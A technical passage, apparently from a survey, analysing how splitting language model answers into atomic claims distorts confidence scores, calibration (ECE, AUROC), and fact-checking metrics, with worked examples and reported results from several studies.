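Here *x_j* is the word at position *j*, *x_j^k* is one of its alternatives, and *x_{<j}* is the text before it. Suppose that after "was elected in" the model gives a probability of 0.30 to "1987", 0.20 to "1989" and 0.40 to "Leeds". The probability of "1987" is low largely because the model could have named a place instead. CCP excludes "Leeds" and gives "1987" a value of 0.30/(0.30 + 0.20) = 0.6. The confidence in a claim is the product of the CCP values of its words.

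Function words always get a value of 1. Fadeeva and colleagues identify them with the NLTK software library's standard stop-word list, which includes "not", "some" and "about". Ignoring function words raised CCP's AUROC from 0.63 to 0.66 on biographies by Vicuna 13B, a 2023 model, so the rule seems to help overall. But it means a model's uncertainty over "about", or even over "not", can't lower the score.

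The split also affects the values of individual words, because the inference model receives only the claim's own words up to the one under test. When Fadeeva and colleagues gave it the whole sentence up to that point, AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.59. With no context, it was 0.64. They attribute the drop to the inference model attending to the shared text when the context is long and predicting entailment too often. If so, a decomposer that produces longer claims will tend to raise CCP, since the model will misclassify more rival facts as paraphrases.

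### Unmatched and shared words

For Vicuna 13B, about 5% of claims couldn't be matched to words in the original sentence, because the matching model either declined to answer or listed words that weren't there. Fadeeva and colleagues left these claims out. Under the bound for missing claims given earlier, if the ECE were 0.10 on the remaining 95%, it could be anywhere from 0.045 to 0.145 on the full list. The unmatched claims may well be unusual, since claims that the decomposer heavily reworded are probably harder to match.

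Other words belong to several claims. Suppose CCP gives "elected" 0.9, "city" and "council" 0.95 each, "1987" 0.6, and the remaining words 1. The claim that Lind was elected in 1987 scores 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and the claim that she was elected to the city council scores 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.81. The doubt about "elected" correctly lowers both scores, because both claims are false if she was appointed instead. But multiplying the two scores to get the probability that both claims are true counts that doubt twice and gives 0.44. Multiplying the word scores, with each word counted once, gives 0.49.

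Fadeeva and colleagues highlight the words of unreliable claims in the answer, except words that also belong to a reliable claim, so "Mara Lind" stays unhighlighted when only the year is doubtful. A decomposer that produces many overlapping claims will leave more words unhighlighted, including some that should be highlighted.

### Scoring the rewritten claim afresh

Giving the model the rewritten claim as new text and calculating the probability of its tokens is simpler, but it measures something different because the tokens no longer follow the same words. In the source answer, the name "Mara Lind" follows a question about Mara Lind, so it is almost certain. At the start of a new text, it is one of many possible names. If "Mara" has a probability of 0.001 there, the product of the token probabilities for the whole claim can't exceed 0.001, however sure the model is of the year. Putting the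 original question before the claim mostly solves the problem with the name, but the year still follows different words from those in the answer. Amit and colleagues give this separation of the signal from the original text as one reason for scoring only spans that the model wrote.

The signals also differ in how they treat identifying details that a decomposer adds. Suppose the claim becomes "Mara Lind, the Scottish politician, was elected in 1987". A fresh score covers "Scottish", but CCP has no value for it because the original sentence has no matching word. The verifier still checks the added detail and may reject the claim because Lind is Welsh.

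Tracing words back can overstate confidence in a claim, because each word's probability depends on everything the model has already written. Suppose the answer says that Lind was elected in 1987 and left eight years later, in 1995. The model gives "1987" a probability of 0.6 and, after writing that year and "eight years later", gives "1995" a probability of 0.95. The claim that she left in 1995 therefore scores 0.95, but that is the model's confidence in 1995 if the election year is right. If such departure dates are correct 95% of the time after a correct election year and 10% of the time after a wrong one, they are correct 61% of the time overall (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.10), so the score is too high by 0.34.

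Keeping the two dates in one claim removes this error. The product is 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57, which is how often both dates are correct. If the sentence is split, the first claim's score is still sound, but the second claim's score is conditional on the first being true.

Dropped qualifiers cause a similar mismatch. In "who reportedly began as a nurse", the model generated "nurse" after "reportedly", so the word's probability partly reflects what has been reported. That probability will tend to be too high for the claim without "reportedly".

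### Claims cut directly from the answer

Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2025), in *MUCH*, object that losing 5% of claims is unacceptable in many applications. Their benchmark avoids matching by using a fixed rule that starts a new claim at each function word or punctuation mark, treating several in a row as one boundary. Every claim is therefore an unbroken run of the answer's tokens, and no two claims share a token. Splitting takes about 0.2% of the time needed to generate the answers.

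The resulting claims are about five tokens long, and many make no sense alone. For example, the rule splits "The first Carolingian king was Clovis" before "was", and nobody could check "was Clovis" without the rest of the sentence. Human and machine annotators therefore judged the claims in context, with instructions to mark only the false part as incorrect. The inference model behind CCP also needs context, so Dentan and colleagues gave it the eight tokens on either side of the token being tested. With this change, CCP reached an AUROC of 0.772 on short factual answers by four open models. This is close to its 0.74 on another benchmark, which they take as a sign that the change preserved CCP's behaviour, but a comparison across datasets is weak evidence of that.

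*Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2026) presents a later method that compares alternative tokens without using the surrounding text. In its opening example, a model has written "and $1," and must complete the price. If "699" and "499" are both likely, the price is uncertain. If "an" and "the" are both likely a little later, only the wording is uncertain. The method estimates whether two candidate tokens contradict each other from the words that usually appear beside them in Wikipedia. "699" and "499" can replace each other in a text, so they have similar neighbours, and the method treats them as contradictory. It then combines these estimates with the tokens' probabilities into an entropy measure, which is high when the likely candidates contradict one another.

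The comparison uses only the tokens themselves, so changing the split affects only how the scores are grouped, not any token's score. This makes the method easier to study than CCP, where changing the claim can also change the values of its words.

### One doubtful word among certain ones

Most claims contain several tokens, and the way a signal combines them determines how much claim length matters. Suppose a claim has one doubtful token, a year with probability 0.3, and three other tokens with probability 0.99. The geometric mean, a common choice because it adjusts for length, is

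$$(0.3 \times 0.99^3)^{1/4} \approx 0.73.$$

If a longer version of the claim has eleven tokens at 0.99 beside the same year, the geometric mean rises to 0.90 because of the additional high-probability tokens, even though the probability of the year hasn't changed.

| How the signal combines tokens | Year plus 3 tokens at 0.99 | Year plus 11 tokens at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 0.73 | 0.90 |
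| Ordinary mean | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Product | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The geometric mean is misleading for ranking as well as calibration. A short claim whose four tokens each have probability 0.90 also scores 0.90, so it ties with the long claim even though the long claim contains a year that is probably wrong. Merging claims has the same effect if it surrounds a doubtful word with more certain ones, and so does adding context to a claim before rescoring it.

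The product doesn't dilute the doubt, but length distorts it too. If twelve tokens each have a probability of 0.9 only because the model could have used other words, their product is 0.28, nearly the same as the score of the claim with the doubtful year. CCP reduces this problem by counting paraphrases as agreement, so most words should score close to 1 when only the wording varies.

The product performs best in the published comparisons, though not always by much. Fadeeva and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.66 for the product of CCP values, 0.65 for the geometric and ordinary means, and 0.64 for the minimum, each with a margin of about 0.03. Dentan and colleagues also tried four ways of combining token scores in both of their studies, and the product worked best for every method they tested.

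These comparisons measure how well the scores separate true claims from false ones. Fadeeva and colleagues did not consider the calibration of CCP, and they suggest that rescaling the scores afterward could correct it. A single rescaling would work less well if claim lengths varied a lot. A product of 0.28 could come from a doubtful year in a short claim or from ordinary variation in a long one, and those two claims have different chances of being true.

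### Agreement among resampled answers

Signals based on resampling avoid the answer's tokens altogether. For a claim *c* and resampled answers *y₁*, …, *y_m*, the entailment score described earlier is

$$s(c) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} P(y_j \text{ entails } c),$$

where an inference model supplies each probability. A simpler version counts the share of answers that support the claim. Either way, the claim's exact wording sets the test that every resampled answer has to pass.

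Vague wording makes it easier for answers to support a claim. Suppose six of ten answers state that Lind sat on a city council, two that she sat in a regional assembly and two that she sat in parliament. The claim that she was a city councillor scores 0.6, while the claim that she held elected office scores 1. The vague claim is also more likely to be true, so a high score may be justified, but a score of 1 doesn't account for mistakes that all ten answers share.

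Details have the opposite problem. Suppose three of the ten answers mention that Lind had been a nurse and the other seven don't discuss her early career. The nursing claim scores 0.3, even though no answer contradicts it. The low score may reflect uncertainty about the claim, or only that the model rarely mentions the detail. A fine split produces more such claims because it turns incidental details into separate claims.

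It is tempting to ignore answers that don't mention the detail. In *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*, Zhang and colleagues tested both rules:

$$\text{omission counts against: } \frac{K_s}{K}, \qquad \text{omission ignored: } \frac{K_s}{K_s + K_c}.$$

Here *K* is the number of resampled answers, *K_s* is the number that support the claim, and *K_c* is the number that conflict with it. The nursing claim scores 0.3 under the first rule and 1 under the second. The table gives results for biographies written by three models from 2023 and 2024.

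| Model | ECE, omission counts against | ECE, omission ignored | AUROC, omission counts against | AUROC, omission ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 10.0% | 37.4% | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Mistral-7B | 13.7% | 42.2% | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2-7B | 10.9% | 41.7% | 0.84 | 0.66 |

The first rule also had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC for all three models on the two other datasets. Models evidently invent many details that they don't repeat, so a detail's absence from other answers is, on average, useful evidence against it. But a true detail that is rarely mentioned still gets too low a score. Merging two such details into one claim lowers the score further, because an answer then has to mention both.

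An unresolved pronoun in a claim can make its score too high or too low. Suppose the claim is "She served until 1995", where "she" is Lind, and a resampled answer states that Lind left office in 1998 and that her colleague Ann Roe served until 1995. An inference model may count the statement about Roe as support. For another answer that gives the right date for Lind, the model may return a neutral verdict because nothing identifies "she". Putting Lind's name in the claim solves both problems, but adding "the Scottish politician" means that each resampled answer must also support that description.

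### Splitting the resampled answers too

To compute the entailment score, the decomposer splits only one answer into claims. Other methods split every resampled answer, so their scores also depend on how the decomposer handles text that the reader never sees.

One approach compares each claim with the closest claim from each resampled answer. As Bouchard and colleagues write it,

$$s(c) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\;\max_{c' \in D(y_j)} \eta(c', c),$$

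where *D*(*y_j*) is the list of claims from answer *y_j*, and η measures how well one claim agrees with another. Suppose the original claim is that Lind was elected to the city council in 1987. A resampled answer states the same thing, but the decomposer splits it into "Lind was elected to the city council" and "Lind was elected in 1987". The complete answer entails the original claim, but neither piece does so alone. A difference in splitting therefore looks like a lack of agreement.

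The score can also be too high. If η is one minus the probability of contradiction, an unrelated claim such as "Lind enjoyed sailing" gets a value close to 1 because it doesn't contradict anything about the election. Taking the maximum over all the claims would then give a high score even if another claim in the same answer names a different year. The more claims the decomposer produces, the more likely it is that at least one is unrelated.

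Bouchard and colleagues tested matching only between sentences. With about 25 claims per answer and ten resampled answers, matching claims would have required roughly 6,250 comparisons per question. For non-contradiction, the average sentence score correlated less with the whole biography's accuracy when they matched sentences than when they compared each sentence with complete answers. This held for all five models, and for Gemini-2.5-Pro the correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.28 with matching. Taking the maximum may be part of the reason, but matching also changes how much text the inference model receives.

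*Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs* (2024, by Jiang, Ruan and colleagues, a different team from the one behind Core) splits several answers into claims, merges the claims into one list without repeats, and draws a graph with a line from each answer to every claim it entails. Counting a claim's lines gives the share of answers that support it. Other measures also use the rest of the graph, on the theory that a more central claim is more likely to be true.

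The merging step can produce different lists from the same set of answers, depending on the order in which claims are added. A language model goes through the answers' lists one after another and adds a claim to the merged list only if no claim already there entails it. If "Lind was elected in 1987" is already there, the model doesn't add "Lind was elected". If "Lind was elected" comes first, both claims stay, because the shorter one doesn't entail the longer one.

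Additional claims can then change the scores of claims that haven't changed at all. One measure, closeness centrality, divides the smallest possible total distance from a claim to everything else in the graph by the actual total:

$$\text{closeness}(c) = \frac{m + 2(n-1)}{\sum_v \text{dist}(c, v)},$$

where *m* is the number of answers, *n* the number of claims, and distance the number of lines on the shortest path. Suppose all four of a model's answers state that Lind was elected to the council, and two also give the year 1987. The claim about the year is one step from each of the two answers that support it, three steps from each of the others, and two steps from the claim about the council. The total is 10 and the smallest possible total is 6, so its closeness is 0.60.

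Now suppose the decomposer splits one answer more finely and adds five minor claims that no other answer supports:

| Where the five additional claims come from | Answers supporting 1987 | Closeness of the 1987 claim |
|---|---|---|
| No additional claims | 2 of 4 | 0.60 |
| An answer that gives the year | 2 of 4 | 0.80 |
| An answer that omits the year | 2 of 4 | 0.53 |

The model's answers about the year are the same in every row.

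PageRank, which both studies also tried, is even more sensitive to the number of claims because its values across the whole graph add up to 1. In Bouchard and colleagues' experiments, the merged lists had around 75 claims, about three times as many as the list from a single answer. The average PageRank in such a graph, which also includes the answers, is a little over 0.01. That is far too low as a probability for claims that are true about 70% of the time, which explains why the ECE for PageRank was always above 0.6. Splitting the answers twice as finely would roughly halve the average.

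The measures can still rank claims well. For all five models and both question sets, the best graph-based measure had an AUROC within 0.01 of the best score from comparing claims with complete answers. Jiang and colleagues wanted to identify and remove false claims, so they evaluated ranking rather than calibration. Using the graph-based scores as probabilities would require rescaling them.

### Turning claims into questions

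In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues published a method in *Nature* that tests a claim by asking about it indirectly. As Bouchard and colleagues describe it, the method splits the answer into statements called factoids, and a language model writes questions to which each factoid is the answer. The model under test then answers each question several times. The method groups answers with the same meaning and calculates their semantic entropy,

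$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k,$$

where *p_k* is the share of answers in group *k*. If every answer has the same meaning, the entropy is zero and confidence is high.

Factoids are larger than the claims in most recent work, and one can contain several atomic claims. Bouchard and colleagues applied the method to smaller claims and got worse results than Farquhar and colleagues had. Bouchard's team inspected the claims by hand and found that many were poorly suited to generating questions.

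One of their examples is the claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor. "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several correct answers, because she is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer. "Who worked as an actor?" has thousands of correct answers. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" has only one, but it states the claim in the question. The original sentence listed all five professions, so "What professions did Katherine Ryan hold?" is a much better question, with the complete list as its answer.

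Suppose a model answers the first question six times, with "comedian" three times and "writer", "presenter" and "actress" once each. Every answer is correct, but the entropy is 1.24, out of a maximum of 1.79 for six different answers, so the signal would indicate considerable doubt about a true claim.

A poor question can also give a false claim high confidence. In Bouchard and colleagues' general formula, the signal compares the new answers with each other, not with the claim. If the original answer had wrongly called Ryan a dentist, the decomposer's claim could lead to the same question about her profession. Six answers of "comedian" would agree perfectly, so the claim that she was a dentist would get the highest possible confidence. Comparing the new answers with the original claim would prevent this.

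The table gives the AUROC of the best question-based score for claims and for sentences.

| Model | Biographies, claims | Biographies, sentences | Science and geography, claims | Science and geography, sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.654 | 0.678 | 0.590 | 0.581 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.644 | 0.669 | 0.557 | 0.549 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.623 | 0.690 | 0.582 | 0.633 |
| GPT-4o | 0.618 | 0.646 | 0.555 | 0.593 |
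| Llama 4 | 0.634 | 0.667 | 0.578 | 0.573 |

Sentences did better in seven of the ten comparisons, including all five for biographies. The three exceptions are all in science and geography, where the differences were under 0.01. By contrast, scores that compare the text directly with resampled answers did worse on sentences in every case.

Bouchard and colleagues wrote two questions for each sentence but only one for each claim. Averaging over two questions should make a score less noisy, so some of the advantage of sentences may come from the extra question rather than from the larger unit. More questions wouldn't solve the problem in the Ryan example, though. If a claim contains one item from a list, most natural questions about it have several right answers.

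### Asking the model about the claim

The most direct approach is to show the model a claim and ask whether it is true. P(True) is the probability that the model assigns to answering "True". The model can instead state its confidence as a number. Both signals depend on the rewritten claim itself and on whatever else is in the prompt.

A claim judged alone must include all the context needed to judge it, and even "Mara Lind served until 1995" doesn't specify the office. A model can answer "True" because the statement sounds plausible, or "False" because it has matched the name to someone else. The biography figures given earlier for Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B come from Zhang and colleagues' larger test of P(True) with and without context. Each cell gives the figure for the claim alone, then the figure with context.

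| Model | Questions | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Biographies | 32.6% / 35.5% | 0.745 / 0.745 |
| Llama-3-8B | LongFact | 14.3% / 11.9% | 0.698 / 0.744 |
| Llama-3-8B | WildHallu | 19.2% / 12.5% | 0.793 / 0.835 |
| Mistral-7B | Biographies | 30.2% / 24.8% | 0.752 / 0.775 |
| Mistral-7B | LongFact | 20.4% / 15.7% | 0.666 / 0.753 |
| Mistral-7B | WildHallu | 24.0% / 20.6% | 0.751 / 0.798 |
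| Qwen2-7B | Biographies | 29.3% / 26.5% | 0.755 / 0.755 |
| Qwen2-7B | LongFact | 16.1% / 13.9% | 0.747 / 0.779 |
| Qwen2-7B | WildHallu | 18.7% / 17.2% | 0.801 / 0.812 |

WildHallu contains questions about people and things that came up in real conversations with chatbots. Context reduced the ECE in eight of the nine cases, all except Llama-3-8B on biographies, and never lowered the AUROC. It helped ranking least on biographies, perhaps because most biographical claims already name the person. The models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, so the effect may differ in size for current ones.

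Supplying the complete source answer is a bigger change than supplying a topic. It resolves pronouns and restores qualifiers that the decomposer dropped, but it also shows the model its other statements, including false ones. If the answer wrongly gives 1987 as the year of Lind's election and mentions eight years in office, an incorrect departure date of 1995 will look consistent. Each wrong date may then make the model more confident in the other. Token probabilities depend on earlier text in the same way. A topic or the original question identifies the subject without showing the model those mistakes.

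When a model judges claims in a batch, its confidence in each one can also depend on the rest of the decomposer's list. Zhang and colleagues say an advantage of judging claims separately is that they can't influence each other, but their main comparison doesn't include a batch. This influence could sometimes help. A model that sees "Lind was elected" beside "Lind was elected in 1987" might notice that the second can't be more probable than the first. But a list full of trivial claims might make a doubtful year look worse by comparison, or lead the model to give everything a high score. A researcher could measure the effect by scoring the same claims separately, in a list, and in the same list with the order shuffled or trivial claims added. Any change in the scores would come from the batch, since the claims and their labels would be the same.

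Claim size also affects confidence when the model is asked directly whether a claim is true. One doubtful date in a merged claim should lower P(True) for the whole claim, but this isn't guaranteed, as it is with the product of token probabilities. If the model bases its answer mainly on the familiar parts of the claim, P(True) will be too high.

Stated numbers are also coarser than probabilities. Zhang and colleagues asked models to rate whole claims from 0 to 10. In seven of the nine combinations of model and dataset, these ratings ranked claims less well than P(True) for the claim alone. If a model uses only a few of the available numbers, claims that differ in one detail will often get the same rating.

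### How the split affects each signal

The last column gives the direction in which the split is likely to push the score, relative to the claim's chance of being true.

| Signal | Text actually scored | Sensitivity to the split | Likely direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token probability | Words in the source answer that match the claim | High for claims of different lengths | Too high when certain words surround a doubtful one |
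| Product of token probabilities | The same words | High for long claims | Too low when the wording could vary; too high for a claim that relies on an earlier mistake |
| Claim-Conditioned Probability | The same words and their likely alternatives | Moderate; depends on the matching and on the claim's other words | Too high if the doubt lies in a function word or an earlier claim |
| Token probability of the rewritten claim | New text that the model didn't write | High; every change of wording matters | Product too low if the name is unexpected; mean too high if added words are predictable |
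| Entailment by resampled answers | The claim against complete answers | High for details and unresolved references | Too low for true details that other answers omit; either way for pronouns |
| Matching claims between answers | The claim against claims from other answers | Very high; every answer's split matters | Too low if a fact is split differently; too high if an unrelated claim counts as agreement |
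| Graph-based scores | The claim's position among all answers and claims | Very high; other claims can change the score | Either way for closeness; far too low for PageRank without rescaling |
| Question-based scores | New answers to a question about the claim | High for very small claims | Too low if several answers are correct; too high if the answers agree but don't address the claim |
| P(True) or stated confidence, claim alone | The rewritten claim | High if the claim lacks context | Either way if the subject is unclear; too high if familiar parts hide a doubtful one |
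| P(True) or stated confidence, with the source answer | The claim and the answer around it | Lower for missing context | Too high if other mistakes in the answer support the claim |
| P(True) or stated confidence, in a batch | The claim and the rest of the list | Depends on which other claims are present | Uncertain |

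## Extraction errors and tests that swap the decomposer

Sometimes a decomposer produces a claim that the answer never made. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) gives the example of a text that falsely states that Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal founded the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. The decomposer returned four true claims, each denying that one of the men had founded one of the institutions.

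A verifier that reads only the claims would count four correct statements and no errors. The measured calibration then depends on the confidence signal. Suppose the model wrote the original sentence with high confidence. If the signal uses the token probabilities of the original words, all four claims have high scores and "true" labels, so an overconfident model looks well calibrated. If the signal comes from asking the model whether each denial is true, a model whose answers are consistent with its original sentence will say no and look underconfident. Neither measurement shows that the model was confident about something false.

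Wanner and colleagues describe this as an attribution problem. A metric like FActScore attributes its result to the model that wrote the text, even though the decomposer may have caused some of the errors.

### How extraction errors change ECE and AUROC

A decomposer may more often turn a true statement into a false claim. Suppose a model makes 1,000 statements with a confidence of 0.8, and 800 of them are true. The decomposer changes a name or number in 50 random statements, making all 50 claims false. Forty of those statements were true, so measured accuracy falls from 80% to 76%.

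| Case | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| No altered claims | 0 | 0.50 |
| Altered claims keep the score of 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Altered claims score 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.60 |

If the decomposer alters a claim, a signal computed from the original words leaves the claim's score unchanged. A signal computed from the new wording gives the claim a low score if it detects the error. AUROC then rises to 0.60 because the model detects the decomposer's mistakes. It is no better at detecting its own mistakes, so the higher AUROC doesn't help someone reading the original answer.

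### The main kinds of extraction error

Hu and colleagues looked for errors in cases where a fact-checking system judged a whole text correctly but reached the wrong verdict after splitting it. They sorted the errors into four categories: omission, ambiguity, over-splitting and altered meaning. Altered meaning includes invented content, which has its own row in the table. The example in that row comes from Wanner and colleagues, and the others come from Hu and colleagues.

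| Error | Source text | What the decomposer did |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | French authorities cancelled the visas of 183 Pakistanis and deported 118 because Imran Khan had criticized Emmanuel Macron's comments on Islam. | Extracted the cancellations and deportations but left out the reason |
| Ambiguity | Robert Koch discovered the bacterium that causes tuberculosis in 1882. | Wrote a claim about when "the bacterium" was discovered |
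| Over-splitting | North America, Europe and Asia surround the Arctic Ocean. | Wrote a separate claim for each continent |
| Altered meaning | Marcos and Rizal founded the World Bank and the IMF. | Wrote four denials |
| Invented content | Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher and food critic. | Added that he was a dancer |

An answer can look more accurate when the decomposer omits part of it. In the visa example, the decomposer drops the reason, which is harder to verify than the numbers. Another text claimed that other countries had proved the US Food and Drug Administration wrong to withdraw its approval of hydroxychloroquine as a Covid drug. The decomposer reduced this to three claims, one of which was that other countries "have proved something". That claim is almost certainly true, but it leaves out the accusation against the agency.

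Some errors fit more than one category. Hu and colleagues classify the Arctic Ocean example as over-splitting, but also note that a separate claim for each continent could suggest that the continent surrounds the ocean by itself. A verifier that reads the claims this way would reject all three, although the original sentence is correct.

The estimates of how common each error is come from GPT-4o, which examined the lists of claims produced with the FActScore and VeriScore prompts. The results are shown in bar charts without exact percentages. Over-splitting was common with both prompts but considerably more common with FActScore's, which is written to produce small facts. VeriScore's prompt more often left out context, probably because it extracts only verifiable claims. FActScore's prompt also produced more ambiguous claims when the source text was already short.

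These frequencies are approximate. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o on 83% of a sample of 100 lists, so their estimates of the share of lists with a given error could differ by as much as 17 percentage points. The charts also count lists, not claims, so a list of 20 claims counts as over-split even if only one of them is redundant.

### Measuring faithfulness

The obvious way to find extraction errors is to check each claim against the source answer instead of outside evidence. Wanner and colleagues' DecompScore works this way. It follows the same steps as FActScore, but the verifier reads the sentence that the decomposer split instead of a Wikipedia article. For *N* answers *a₁*, …, *a_N* and a decomposer *D*,

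$$\text{DecompScore}(D) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl|\{c \in D(a_i) : \text{the source sentence supports } c\}\bigr|.$$

Wanner and colleagues calculated the average number of supported claims per answer for biographies that 12 language models wrote about 500 people for the FActScore study. They split the biographies into claims using six prompts and one grammatical parser, PredPatt, which picks out verbs with their subjects and objects. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct ran the prompts and turned the parser's fragments into sentences.

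One prompt came from WiCE, a 2023 dataset for checking claims from Wikipedia. Wanner and colleagues wrote another with examples based on Bertrand Russell's logical atomism, in which each claim gives one property of a thing or one relation between two things. The table shows results averaged over the 12 models.

| Decomposer | Claims per biography | DecompScore | Share of claims supported by the source | FActScore |
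|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with Russell-style examples | 43.5 | 42.3 | 96.0% | 33.0% |
| FActScore prompt with one example | 33.9 | 33.4 | 96.5% | 35.3% |
| Prompt to split as much as possible | 32.9 | 32.1 | 97.2% | 34.9% |
| FActScore prompt | 32.6 | 31.7 | 97.2% | 35.3% |
| PredPatt parser | 33.2 | 29.2 | 86.0% | 24.1% |
| Prompt with a grammatical parse | 28.1 | 27.1 | 93.9% | 33.8% |
| WiCE prompt | 20.2 | 20.0 | 98.1% | 33.0% |

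DecompScore increases with the number of claims as well as their faithfulness. The WiCE prompt has the highest share of supported claims but the lowest DecompScore because it splits sentences less. PredPatt has a higher DecompScore than two of the prompts, even though the source doesn't support 14% of its claims. Its output included "The bachelor possessed a master's degree" and "Rights are civil". The share of supported claims is therefore more useful than DecompScore for calibration, but it doesn't account for omissions.

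Wanner and colleagues also counted the claims that an inference model classified as entailed by the source. These counts had a correlation of 0.998 with DecompScore. This is weaker confirmation than it sounds because most claims pass each test, so a decomposer that writes more claims will have higher counts on both. The correlation doesn't show how often the two tests give the same verdict on a particular claim's faithfulness.

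Metropolitansky and Larson test extracted claims for entailment (the source supports each claim), coverage (the claims include the source's verifiable information), and decontextualization (the claims keep the context needed to judge them). Their own extraction method, Claimify, did better than existing methods in their evaluation. It extracts a claim from an ambiguous sentence only when its confidence in the sentence's meaning is high. This should prevent some misreadings, but it may also leave a model's vaguest statements out of calibration measurements.

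*DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) automates similar checks with a small trained classifier. Its completeness score is the probability that the claims together support the source text, and its correctness score is the share of claims that the source supports. For a third score, it groups overlapping claims and calculates the entropy of the groups, so a list of paraphrases scores low. Huang introduced this score partly because a decomposer could get a high DecompScore by repeating the same fact in different words.

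The evidence for DecMetrics is weak. The classifier was 99.1% accurate on synthetic examples like those used to train it, but only 83.3% and 72.0% accurate on two standard inference datasets. Three existing models scored above 92% on both, although they had been trained on those datasets. The benchmark for comparing decomposers averages only about 1.5 claims per text, so many of its texts need little or no splitting. Huang also trained a decomposer to do well on the three scores. All seven fact-checking systems tested gave less accurate verdicts when using its claims than when using GPT-4's.

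A decomposer's claims can also be compared with a list written by people. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) had annotators extract 4,956 claims from 500 Chinese answers for *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification*. They counted a model's claim as a match if its wording was close enough to one of the annotators' claims. With three examples in the prompt, the best of seven models, Llama-3-8B, had an F1 of 44%. Fine-tuning it on 350 of the annotated answers raised its F1 to 64%.

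A low score on this benchmark doesn't necessarily mean the claims are unfaithful, because two people could split a sentence differently without misrepresenting it. Some of the improvement from fine-tuning may come from learning how these annotators preferred to write claims.

### Two audits by hand

Bouchard and colleagues checked the 410 claims their decomposer extracted from 15 answers. They found one unfaithful claim and 13 that needed more context, besides the three missing claims mentioned earlier.

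In *VETSCORE*, Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) checked 120 segments of answers to veterinary questions. A segment is the text between one citation and the next, usually about a sentence. They found problems in 11 (9%). In five, the decomposer had slightly changed the meaning. In three, it hadn't split the text fully, and in two it had left a reference unresolved. In the remaining segment, it had produced uninformative claims.

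| Finding | Bouchard and colleagues | Kartáč and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text checked | 15 answers | 120 segments |
| Claims extracted | 410 | About 500 |
| Unfaithful or changed meaning | 1 claim | 5 segments |
| Missing context | 13 claims | 2 segments |
| Omissions | 3 claims | None |

The second audit's number of claims is an estimate based on the full dataset, in which 1,200 segments produced 4,986 claims.

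Comparing one unfaithful claim in 410 with problems in 9% of segments would be misleading, because a segment contains about four claims and one faulty claim is enough to flag it. If each of the 11 flagged segments contains one faulty claim, about 2% of the claims in the veterinary audit had a problem. In Bouchard and colleagues' audit, 3.4% of the extracted claims were unfaithful or needed context.

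The difference in missing context may come partly from the instructions. Kartáč and colleagues gave their decomposer the earlier text of the answer, back to the last heading, so that it could resolve references. The audits also had different standards. Incomplete splitting counts as a problem in the veterinary audit even when every claim is faithful. The subject also matters, since a small change to a sentence about drug dosage may be more noticeable and more serious than one to a biography.

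Both audits found fewer problems than Wanner and colleagues' automatic check, in which the source didn't support about 2% to 6% of the claims from the six prompts. An older model generated those claims and another language model judged them, so some of the apparent errors may be the judge's. Hu and colleagues' judge also flagged splitting that was unnecessary but harmless.

To measure how much the errors mattered, Kartáč and colleagues then wrote correct claims for the 11 flagged segments and reran the rest of their system. The system's score is the share of supported claims, weighted by how much harm each claim could do if it were wrong. A claim with the highest harm rating counts about 50 times as much as one with the lowest. Correcting the claims raised or lowered the flagged segments' scores by 0.07 on average. Averaged over all 120 segments, the change was 0.006.

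This is reassuring about the system's average score but less informative about calibration, because the experiment didn't measure the answering model's confidence in its claims. An error in a low-risk claim could also reverse that claim's correctness label while barely changing the weighted score.

Small audits can't rule out uncommon errors. If the 410 claims were independent, finding one unfaithful claim would be consistent with a true rate between almost zero and about 1.4%. The claims came from only 15 answers, so the real uncertainty is greater. For the veterinary audit, the 95% interval for the share of segments with problems is about 5% to 16%. Kartáč and colleagues found no invented content, but it could still occur in up to about 2.5% of segments.

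Neither audit shows which confidence scores the errors affect. Suppose a decomposer alters 1% of 1,000 claims, and all ten altered claims are among the 100 that score 0.95. If 95 of those 100 claims were originally true and the decomposer made ten of the true ones false, the group's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. The overall ECE rises by only 0.01, but a system that shows users only its most confident claims would look overconfident by 0.10. A larger audit could detect this by sampling equal numbers of claims from each range of scores.

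### Changing the decomposer while keeping the answers

Wanner and colleagues used the same biographies and the same verifier with every decomposer, yet the average FActScore ranged from 24.1% to 35.3%. Most of that range is due to the parser, PredPatt, since the six prompts differed by only 2.3 percentage points. If every biography had a confidence of 0.35, the average gap between confidence and accuracy would be at most 0.02 with any prompt, but 0.11 with PredPatt.

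The examples in a prompt seem to affect the split more than the instructions do. Two prompts with the same examples but different instructions had DecompScores of 31.7 and 32.1. The Russell-style prompt used the same example sentences but split them into smaller claims, and its DecompScore was 42.3. It extracted about 11 more claims per biography than the FActScore prompt and gave a FActScore 2.3 points lower.

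The averages also hide differences between the models that wrote the biographies. The Russell-style and WiCE prompts have the same average FActScore, 33.0%, but the Russell-style prompt gives GPT-4 a lower score than WiCE does (51.1% vs. 54.8%) and gives Alpaca 13B, a small model from 2023, a higher one (38.9% vs. 35.1%).

Changing the decomposer can change which model scores highest. GPT-4 had the highest FActScore with all six prompts, but with PredPatt it scored 35.6%, slightly behind ChatGPT at 36.8% and Alpaca 65B at 36.5%. GPT-4's biographies hadn't changed, so its lower rank came from the way PredPatt split them.

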